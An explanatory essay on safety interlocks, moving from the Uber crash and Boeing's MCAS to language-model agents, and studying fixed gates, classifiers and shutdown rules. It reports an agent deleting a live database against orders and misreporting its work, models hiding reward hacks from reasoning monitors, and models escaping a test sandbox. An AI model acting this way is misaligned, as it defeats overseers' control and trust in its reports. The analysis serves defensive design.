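The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Volvo simulated what its own system would have done. The table compares the reconstruction with the simulation.

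| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Volvo's system, in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 2.5 | Classifies her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane | Warns the driver |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around her | |
| 1.4 | | Starts emergency braking |
| 1.2 | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |

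Uber's sensors detected the woman in plenty of time. But the software kept reclassifying her and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not track her steady walk across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software checked the hazard, and the human safety driver was supposed to take over, but the car gave her no signal that the second had begun. Afterwards, the software braked hard only if the crash was still avoidable, and not to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

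Uber's braking limits were part of the problem, along with the suppression. They capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 19.3 m/s. If it had started braking at once within those limits, it would still have hit the woman at roughly 56 km/h, compared with the actual 63 km/h. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the rate of increase to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 37 km/h. These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes themselves.

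Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path and walking speed. With its system active, the car avoided her in 17 because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research in Britain also recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy. The car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

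Uber and Volvo had technical reasons for switching the system off. Their radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. The car's brake module also had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on priority rules. When testing resumed nine months later, Volvo's system stayed on.

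With that system off, the last safeguard was the safety driver. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about people's known tendency to stop paying attention to an automated system that usually works. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

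### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, these engines would have made the control column feel lighter near a stall than the rules allow. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

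Like a safety interlock, MCAS followed a fixed rule and acted without waiting for the pilots. It was not strictly an interlock, because its purpose was to give the controls the required feel, but it shows what can happen when an automatic mechanism acts on a false reading and people cannot easily counter it.

MCAS originally read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Pilots could use a switch to trim the nose back up, but MCAS reset when they released it. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Each push moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of its current position, so repeated pushes could add up to more than the pilots could counter by pulling on the column.

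This happened to Lion Air Flight 610 on 29 October 2018. A repair shop had miscalibrated the left sensor, which at one point read 18 degrees while the right one read −3. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, lists 26 MCAS activations in less than six and a half minutes. The captain kept trimming the nose back up, and for most of that time the stabiliser setting stayed between about 4.5 and 6.3 units.

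The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were mostly shorter. Within a minute the trim setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. The first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, but the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. All 189 people on board died. According to SKYbrary, a false reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 the following March, and 157 people died.

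The pilots did have an override, a pair of cut-out switches that disconnected the stabiliser motor. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault, used the switches and regained control, according to FlightGlobal's *Ill-fated 737 Max crew left unaware*. That crew knew mechanics had just replaced the sensor, which may have helped.

The crew of Flight 610 had to work out what was wrong despite several misleading warnings, including a control column that shook to signal a stall. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS and had rejected an indicator light for it. An override was of little use to pilots who didn't know about the system they needed to override. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report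 finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required a redesign. The new software compares both sensors and shuts MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. On Flight 610 they differed by 21 degrees. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle becomes too large, and it cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can no longer control the aircraft with the column alone. A warning light comes on when MCAS fails, and after most failures MCAS stays off until mechanics repair it.

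When there may be a fault, the redesigned MCAS switches itself off, whereas a microwave oven's door switch cuts the oven's power. Both choices are right for their machines. The FAA found that the 737 MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS, so it is safer for a faulty MCAS to do nothing. An oven with a broken door switch is safer when it doesn't heat.

### Separate by law, and separate on the road

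Criterion 24 of the US General Design Criteria for nuclear power plants requires the protection system, which shuts the reactor down, to be separate from the control systems that run it. The two may share some components, but if a control component or a shared component fails, what remains must still meet every requirement for a protection system. The criterion also limits connections between the two so that safety is not significantly reduced.

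This rule covers the independence of sensors and signals more thoroughly than most robot designs do. However, separating a safety system from the control system does not protect it from its own faults, such as a software error in every identical copy. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, notes that plants often add a different backup system to guard against such faults.

The need for separation also depends on how great the danger is. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, accepts in its guidance that most small facilities that don't generate power can be safe enough without separating protection from their other systems. Similarly, a small warehouse robot may not need an interlock as independent of its controller as a car's.

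The new Mercedes-Benz CLA, now on sale, runs two software systems in parallel, according to NVIDIA. A neural network trained end to end does most of the driving, while a "classical safety stack", built with conventional methods, adds redundancy and keeps the car within set limits. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the redundancy extends to sensing, planning and carrying out manoeuvres.

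A limited version, which the driver must supervise at all times, is available in the United States for $1,950, according to CBT News' *Mercedes-Benz to roll out urban assisted driving in Germany*. Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety assessor, named the CLA its best performer of 2025. That award covers the whole car, including crash protection, so it does not show how much the second system contributes.

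NVIDIA doesn't explain in either account which system prevails when the two disagree, or how many sensors they share. Two of the five conditions for putting an interlock outside a learned controller concern these points. NVIDIA also says the car can receive software updates over the air. If one update can change both systems, they share a possible cause of failure, even if they run separately on the road.

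### Missed hazards and false alarms

An interlock can fail to act when it should, or act when it should not. Making it more sensitive usually reduces the first error and increases the second. The best balance depends on what each error costs. If p is the probability that a hazard is real, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of acting for no reason, an interlock should act when

p > F / (F + M)

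If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the interlock should act when the probability of a hazard reaches about 0.1%. A low threshold like this suited the Therac-25, because a needless stop only delays a treatment, while a missed overdose can kill. MCAS was close to the opposite case and should have been hard to trigger and easy to stop, but it was neither. Pilots could fly safely without it, and 346 people died after it acted on false readings.

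Extra sensors can reduce both false alarms and missed hazards if the designers choose the right voting rule. Suppose each sensor independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm when there is no hazard, and a 1% chance of missing a real hazard.

| The interlock acts if | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a missed hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor detects a hazard | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors does | 1.99% | 0.01% |
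| Both of two sensors do | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| At least two of three sensors do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The redesigned MCAS needs both sensors to agree before it acts, which suits a mechanism whose false alarms are worse than its misses. A radiation monitor with two sensors should trip when either one does, because a miss is worse than a false alarm. Adding a third sensor reduces both false alarms and misses because it can settle a disagreement between the other two. These figures all assume that the sensors' errors are independent. Voting doesn't help if the same fog, software bug or calibration mistake affects every sensor.

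False alarms also do indirect harm, because people disable interlocks that annoy them. Suppose a sensitive interlock catches 99% of hazards when it is on, but produces so many false alarms that its operators switch it off a fifth of the time. It then catches only about 79% of all hazards (0.99 × 0.8). A less sensitive interlock that catches 95% when it is on, and is off only 1% of the time, catches about 94%. The more sensitive interlock therefore misses more than three times as many hazards.

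Both the F-16 and the Uber car waited before acting to avoid false alarms. Auto GCAS, the F-16's system, waits only while a recovery is still possible, then acts with full strength. Uber's software waited after it had detected an emergency, when every tenth of a second brought the car almost two metres closer. The F-16's approach also depends on knowing how much time is left, which is possible because mountains don't move and engineers know how quickly the aircraft can pull up. A pedestrian's next step is harder to predict, so a car has to leave a larger margin and accept more false alarms.

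Designers may also overestimate how many false alarms they will get. After Uber removed the one-second suppression, it reported no increase in needless hard braking. But by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, so the result may not apply to faster or busier roads.

### Who should be able to override an interlock?

A learned controller should not be able to disable or weaken its interlock, because the interlock exists for the times when the controller is wrong. At most, the controller may make the interlock act earlier or more strongly. Starting the controller should not switch the interlock off either. It did in the Uber car, because engineers had chosen that design, not because the software had learned to do it. If the two systems interfere with each other, engineers should fix the problem before the machine runs in public.

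The case for letting an operator override an interlock is strongest when a false activation could kill and the operator has information that the interlock lacks. An F-16 pilot, for example, may know that the stored map is wrong. The Therac-25's operator was in another room and had only a misleading error message to go on. An operator in that position should not be able to resume treatment with a keystroke, and the machine should stay off until someone has measured the dose it delivered.

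How long an override should last depends on whether a false activation or a missed hazard is the greater danger. On Flight 610, false activation was the greater danger, but the pilots had to keep repeating their corrections because each lasted only until MCAS reset. In such cases, the mechanism should stay off once an operator has stopped it. Where a missed hazard is the greater danger, the override should expire by itself, so that protection returns even if the operator forgets about it or faints. In both cases, the control should be simple, and a clear signal should show that the interlock has acted and whether it is still on.

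Maintainers need stronger access because they have to test, adjust and sometimes disable an interlock. This access should go through a separate channel that the controller cannot reach, that records each use and that closes after a set time. A doctor's pupil-widening drops are a similar override, because the patient's brain cannot produce them, the doctor records their use, and they wear off on their own.

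Aviation already has part of such a channel. Airlines may fly a 737 MAX with certain systems out of order, but only under the restrictions in an FAA-approved equipment list. This lets them postpone some repairs without leaving each crew to decide what is safe.

Maintainers make mistakes as well, so restoring an interlock should include a test of the whole path from its sensor to its action. The mechanics who fitted Flight 610's sensor had a procedure that would have revealed the false calibration, but KNKT could not establish that they carried it out properly. The FAA later required airlines to test both sensors on every grounded 737 MAX before it flew again, using a fixture that held each sensor's vane at a known angle.

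## Can language models and software agents have such a reflex?

A car's interlock can measure the distance to a wall, but no comparable measurement exists for many of the harms people fear from language models. A language model is a neural network that produces text in response to text. A software agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a payment service or a database. A program passes the model's output to a tool, returns the result to the model and repeats this until the task is complete. The language model is the learned controller, and the tools are its actuators.

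The midbrain circuit behind the pupillary light reflex responds to the amount of light and needs no information about what the light shows. A reflex for an agent would need a similarly simple trigger, one that a short program can measure without interpreting the situation.

### Which harms can a fixed rule catch?

Some harms involve an amount, a count, a name or a time that a program can check, while others depend on what a text means and whether it is true.

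| Harm | What a fixed rule can check | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Overspending | Total paid so far | A bad purchase within the limit |
| Deletion of data | Which account is changing which files | Damage to files the account may change |
| Unauthorised access | Whether the account is on a list | Misuse by an account on the list |
| Mass messaging | Messages sent per hour | A single harmful message |
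| Excessive use of power | Watts or processor hours | Harmful work that needs little of either |
| Deception | Nothing that separates lies from true statements | Almost all of it |
| Bad advice | Nothing that separates good advice from bad | Almost all of it |
| Persuasion | Length and number of messages | Almost all of it |

Even when a harm is measurable, an interlock can fail by measuring the wrong thing. An agent with a limit of $50 per purchase can spend $5,000 in 100 purchases, so the limit has to apply to the running total. A rule that blocks the delete command does not stop an agent from overwriting every record with blanks. It is safer to block all changes to important data, or to keep copies the agent's account can't reach.

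Deception is different because the sentence "The backup finished last night" has the same characters whether it is true or false. The limit that Wan and colleagues proved implies that a rule that checks only the sentence lets the lie through as often as the truth. A program could check this particular claim against the backup's log, but there is no such log for most advice and argument. Persuasion can also do harm using only true statements.

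A fixed rule can sometimes catch the result of a deception rather than the deception itself. A fraudulent message may persuade a clerk to pay a false invoice, but if the bank requires a second signature on payments above $10,000, a larger payment still needs one. This works only when the deception leads to a measurable act.

An agent can also cause physical harm without controlling anything physical. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues study a simulated assistant that only tells a human driver what to do. It cannot steer the car, so a gate on its tools would have nothing to block. An automatic brake would still help, because it responds to the obstacle rather than the advice.

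### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and had told the agent in writing to change nothing without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran commands that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

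The freeze existed only as text in the model's input. Such text influences which commands a model produces, but it cannot stop a command from running.

Ordinary databases already have fixed permissions that can block an agent's commands. Each account has a list of operations that the database will carry out for it. If Replit's agent had only had permission to read the live database, the database would have returned an error instead of carrying out the delete command, whether the agent had misread its instructions, lost track of them or ignored them. The agent could have worked on a copy, and Lemkin could have applied the finished changes himself. Soon after the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

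A read-only account protects the data only if the agent has no way around it. The account must not be able to change its own rights, and the administrator's password must not be stored in a file that the agent can read. The arrangement also slows work, because a person has to apply each change. An owner who finds this tedious may give the agent full rights, much as operators switch off interlocks that annoy them.

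Lemkin also reported that the agent had invented data and misreported test results. Read-only access would not have prevented either, or the agent's false statement that the lost data was gone for good. If he had believed it, he might have lost recoverable data.

### Trained behaviour, classifiers and fixed gates

Developers can train a safeguard into the model, run a separate learned classifier beside it, or put a fixed gate in front of the model's tools or hardware.

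| Safeguard | What further training can change | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour trained into the model | All of it | Situations unlike the training examples |
| Separate, frozen classifier | The outputs that the classifier has to judge | Hazards unlike its own training examples |
| Fixed gate | How the model acts within the gate's limits | Every harm that the gate does not measure |

Trained behaviour covers the widest range of harms. A model that can interpret a request can decline to give dangerous advice, which a spending limit cannot do. But this safeguard shares its parameters with everything else the model has learned, so further training can weaken it, even training for another purpose. By the definitions used for the pupil, it is a learned response without a separate pathway.

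A classifier is a second model that reads the main model's inputs or outputs and flags those that look unsafe. Training the main model leaves a frozen classifier unchanged, but the classifier's measured error rate may no longer hold if the retrained model phrases things differently or takes on new tasks.

False alarms are also a problem when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful, and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A reviewer would see about 100 false alarms for each harmful action, and might soon stop reading the flags carefully.

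Pandya and colleagues criticise current classifiers for judging the text of an output instead of its consequences, which makes them unreliable with new hazards. They also point out that most classifiers can only block an output, and that blocking is not always safe. In one of their driving examples, a car is moving at 10 m/s and the nearest obstacle is 26 metres away. If the car is heading for the obstacle and the agent refuses to steer, the car hits it 2.6 seconds later.

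Their alternative is a learned safety filter that replaces dangerous actions with better ones. It starts from a margin, a number that measures how far the world is from a specified failure and becomes negative when the failure occurs. The value of a situation z is

V(z) = max over policies of [min over time of the margin]

V is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to stay safe from now on. If V is negative, no policy can avoid the failure.

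For a shopping agent, the margin could be the bank balance minus the money its owner needs to live on. Suppose the balance is $1,000 and the owner needs $800, so the margin is $200. The agent proposes a $30-a-month subscription that can't be canceled for a year. The first payment leaves a margin of $170, so a rule that checks only today's balance would allow it. If no more money comes in, twelve payments take the margin to $200 − $360 = −$160. V would therefore be negative after the purchase, so the filter should reject it beforehand.

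Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model with about a billion parameters to estimate V and suggest safe replacements. They tested it in simulated driving, online shopping and driving advice. It predicted failures more accurately than guardrails trained on labelled text, and the agents it guarded still performed their tasks well. The filter reads a description of the situation and the proposed action rather than the activity inside the agent's network, so the same filter can guard different models, which Chen's backup reflex for robot arms could not do.

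The failures in these tests, a collision or an overspent budget, can be measured without interpretation. Only predicting them requires learning, and the prediction can be wrong. For spending, designers can often do without the prediction, because a prepaid card declines any payment that would exceed the budget. This is usually harmless, although the owner of the uncancellable subscription would still owe money. A moving car has no fallback as simple as declining a payment.

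A fixed gate has the narrowest coverage and is the hardest to train away. Training cannot change a payment service's limit if the training program has no access to the service, but it can change what the agent does below that limit. If purchases above $50 fail and training rewards completed orders, the agent may learn to split large orders into small ones. A cap on total daily spending removes any benefit from splitting orders.

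The three kinds of safeguard can compensate for one another's failures, provided they do not fail together. A classifier built from the same base model as the agent may misjudge an unusual situation in the same way the agent does, whereas read-only access to a database does not share this weakness.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this reasoning for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might edit the tests so that its faulty program passes.

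*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

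Suppose the run began with 100 hacks, and the 26% rise in telltale features means it ended with 126. Hacks that the reasoning didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted hacking-related words would have recorded a drop of more than half, even though the number of hacks had grown.

The run was small and was not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change, though two runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

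Leaving a model's written reasoning alone during training may not be enough to keep it honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments that trained openly available models with a common penalty for drifting far from their earlier versions. The models learned to hack while their reasoning misleadingly described solving the problem properly, even though the penalty did not judge the reasoning's honesty.

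Some models can also control their written reasoning unusually well. Cheng reports that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro still outperforms all current models on a test of this ability. Nobody had measured the ability when the model was released because the test did not yet exist. A safeguard that relies on written reasoning has a sensor that the learned controller can influence.

A fixed permission avoids this problem for some shortcuts. If the test files are read-only, a coding agent cannot edit them, regardless of its reasoning. But it can still write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. To catch that, a person or another model has to understand the program.

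### Safety rules in firmware

Firmware is software stored in a device's own memory chips, where ordinary programs may be unable to change it. If safety rules were stored there, further training could not remove them, and a cleverly worded message could not change the result of a numerical comparison. The learned model would propose actions, and the firmware could veto them.

A firmware rule could stop a robot when a proposed action is more than 65% likely to kill someone. The threshold is fixed, but no sensor measures the probability of a death, so a learned model has to estimate it by recognising people, predicting how they will move and estimating what the action would do to them. If the model estimates 40% when the true probability is 90%, the firmware works as designed and allows the action. Retraining the model changes which actions trigger the stop, even though the firmware stays the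 same.

The threshold is also strange. Setting F / (F + M), the threshold that balances the cost of a needless stop (F) against that of a missed hazard (M), equal to 0.65 gives

M = F × 0.35 / 0.65 ≈ 0.54 F

The rule therefore makes sense only if a death is about half as bad as a needless stop. A designer could correct this mistake the next day in ordinary software, but in firmware that nobody can change, it would last as long as the device.

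A ban on harming children has the same difficulty, because the device must first recognise a child and a harmful act. A ban on helping to build weapons requires judging what information is for. But a stop command can pass the test if a button sends a signal along its own wire to cut power to the motors, because no part of the system then has to interpret anything.

Any permanent list of prohibitions has three further limits. It cannot cover harms its designers did not think of, and errors in it are hard or impossible to fix. Also, a list stored in firmware is permanent only if the hardware prevents changes, because many devices accept firmware updates from the software that runs on them. A designer might accept the first two limits for a short list of simple rules, but they become more serious as the rules become more ambitious.

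### A circuit with a fixed list of actions

In *Amygdalic Decision Architecture for Embedded AI Systems*, Sudhakar (2026) proposes using a circuit to restrict a device's actions. A camera sends pictures to small neural networks that each answer one question, such as what kind of object is present or roughly how old a person is. Each network passes on only its most likely answer. A separate chip looks up the combination of answers in a table and switches on one of a fixed list of actions. If the combination is not in the table, the device falls back on a safe default, typically doing nothing or calling a human.

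Every path from the networks to an actuator runs through the table, and the table gives a listed action for every input. So if the chip, its data connection and the actuator circuits work correctly, the device cannot perform an action outside the list, even if someone has tampered with the networks. An engineer can verify this narrow guarantee by inspecting the circuit, without understanding the networks.

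Sudhakar states that limiting a system to a list of actions does not make the chosen action right. The proposed medical device's list includes alerting a doctor, giving drug A and giving drug B. If a network misreads the patient's condition, the circuit can give the wrong drug without breaking its guarantee. The proposal also describes a drone whose list includes attacking a target, so a mistaken identification could still start an attack. Even a short list may achieve little. Pandya and colleagues' simulated car has only three steering commands, and an agent can still use them to hit an obstacle.

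The design has an estimated total delay of 11 to 15 milliseconds, close to that of the Unitree G1's contact reflex. Its parts cost $14 to $30, compared with $70 to $205 for a conventional device. Much of the saving comes from replacing motion and proximity sensors with the camera and networks. For a safety interlock, the saving is not worthwhile, because a proximity sensor measures distance without recognising anything, and a reflex needs that kind of trigger. A designer could keep one such sensor and wire it directly to the circuit.

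The table is also hard to fill in. Three networks that distinguish 500 objects, 5 kinds of lighting and 6 age groups have 500 × 5 × 6 = 15,000 possible combinations of answers. Fifty networks with only two answers each have 2⁵⁰, or more than a million billion. Engineers can list only a tiny fraction of these, and Sudhakar leaves open how they should choose. If they list too few, the device will spend much of its time in its default state. If they group combinations too broadly, the table will treat different situations as the same. The sketch also sends each answer as an 8-bit number, which has 256 possible values, too few for its example of 500 objects.

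If the networks pass on only their most likely answer, a network that gives an answer a 51% probability sends the same number as one that gives it 99%. Sudhakar suggests adding an "uncertain" answer that leads to the safe default, but a learned network would determine when to give it. Another suggestion is to wait until the answers for several pictures in a row agree. With a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, waiting for five matching answers adds at least 0.13 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 2.7 metres.

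Sudhakar also leaves to later work the analysis of faults in the chip, the connection and the actuators, and who should decide what goes on the list. Nobody has built a prototype. Although the action list is separate from training, updates to the networks can still change which action the device takes, so Sudhakar calls for a new safety certification after each update in safety-critical uses, even when the circuit is unchanged.

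The circuit is named after the amygdala, a part of the brain that helps animals learn what to fear. The fixed table is more like the pupil's circuit, except that its inputs are the outputs of trained networks rather than the retina's measurements of light.

### Testing the agent below the level it controls

A stop button doesn't need learned inputs because a person decides when to press it, but that person has to notice the danger in time. In *The "big red button" is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that proposals for such buttons focus on whether a system will let people stop it and neglect how people will detect that it needs stopping. By the time they do, the system may already have done harm.

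One example is a self-driving car that keeps learning on the road. It arrives sooner if it doesn't slow down for people waiting at crossings, so it might gradually "unlearn" how to recognise them. No one would have reason to press a stop button until the car drove through a crossing at speed.

Arnold and Scheutz propose an "ethical core", a layer of software just above the hardware that regularly tests the system in simulated situations and can shut it down. The tests would run alongside normal operation, and the system would have no way to learn about or change them. In a car, for example, the core could present simulated pedestrians and detect that the car no longer slowed down.

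The core has to produce realistic scenes and judge the behaviour in them, which takes far more than a simple measurement. It also has to keep its tests secret, because Langlois and Everitt's experiments showed that training can produce a policy that behaves well only in the simulator. A slight difference between a scene and reality could be enough for a policy to distinguish them. Arnold and Scheutz consider it better to verify a transparent design, and propose testing for systems whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect. They see the stop button as a backup, which is a suitable role for it.

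### Microsoft's draft rule on shutdown

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) approaches stopping differently, by setting rules for how the company's own MAI models should behave. Microsoft published the draft on 14 September and invited public comment for six weeks. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the code forbids the models from resisting correction or shutdown and counts any breach as a failure.

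Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, reports that the code requires a model working on its own to have an agreed stopping condition and to get fresh permission to continue past it. The model must not hide its actions from auditors, and should have no more access than it needs. If it can complete a task only by seriously violating the code, it must fail the task.

These rules apply to the model's behaviour, so the model has to follow them. Some have a fixed counterpart that works without its cooperation.

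| Rule in the draft code | Fixed counterpart |
|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | A switch that ends the agent's programs and cancels its access keys |
| Stop at the agreed condition | A timer or action counter that the agent cannot reset |
| Do not hide actions from auditors | A log that the tools write and the agent cannot edit |
| Use as little access as possible | An account without the unnecessary rights |
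| Treat web pages and files as having no authority | None that can recognise every disguised instruction |
| Fail the task if success would break the code | None, because someone has to judge what breaks it |

The rule about web pages and files addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A fixed gate cannot identify every such instruction, but it can limit the damage. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails could use an account that cannot send payments.

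Microsoft was not using the draft in training when the company published it. Hennis reports that Microsoft planned a revised version for the end of the year to guide development from 2027, and that in the draft it calls the code a "north star", not a guarantee of how models behave now. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the company would train its models on the code after the consultation. Even then, the code would be a safeguard trained into the model, and later training could weaken it. Hennis advises companies that use the models to treat the code as evidence of Microsoft's intentions, not as a control.

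The code also covers only Microsoft's own models, not others that the company hosts. A business could lose the shutdown rule by changing to another model within the same product. A switch that cancels access keys would work for both kinds of model.

An external stop is complete only if it reaches every copy of the agent and every program the agent has started, including any on another company's computers. Software boundaries can also fail. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) reports that in July two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the open internet. A model that reliably accepts shutdown is useful in such cases because it may stop even where the external stop does not reach. It is also less likely to look for ways around these controls.

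Operators can make stopping the default by giving an agent access keys that expire unless a person renews them. If the keys last 15 minutes, the agent loses access within 15 minutes of the last renewal, even if nobody notices a problem. But an agent that acts once a second can take 900 actions in that time, so operators also need to limit its spending, deletions and messages.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage, just as cutting the power can make a humanoid fall. Many databases prevent this by treating a group of changes as a single transaction. If the agent stops before the end, the database undoes the whole group. Payments and emails are harder to undo, so a gate should hold them until the agent has finished the steps they depend on.
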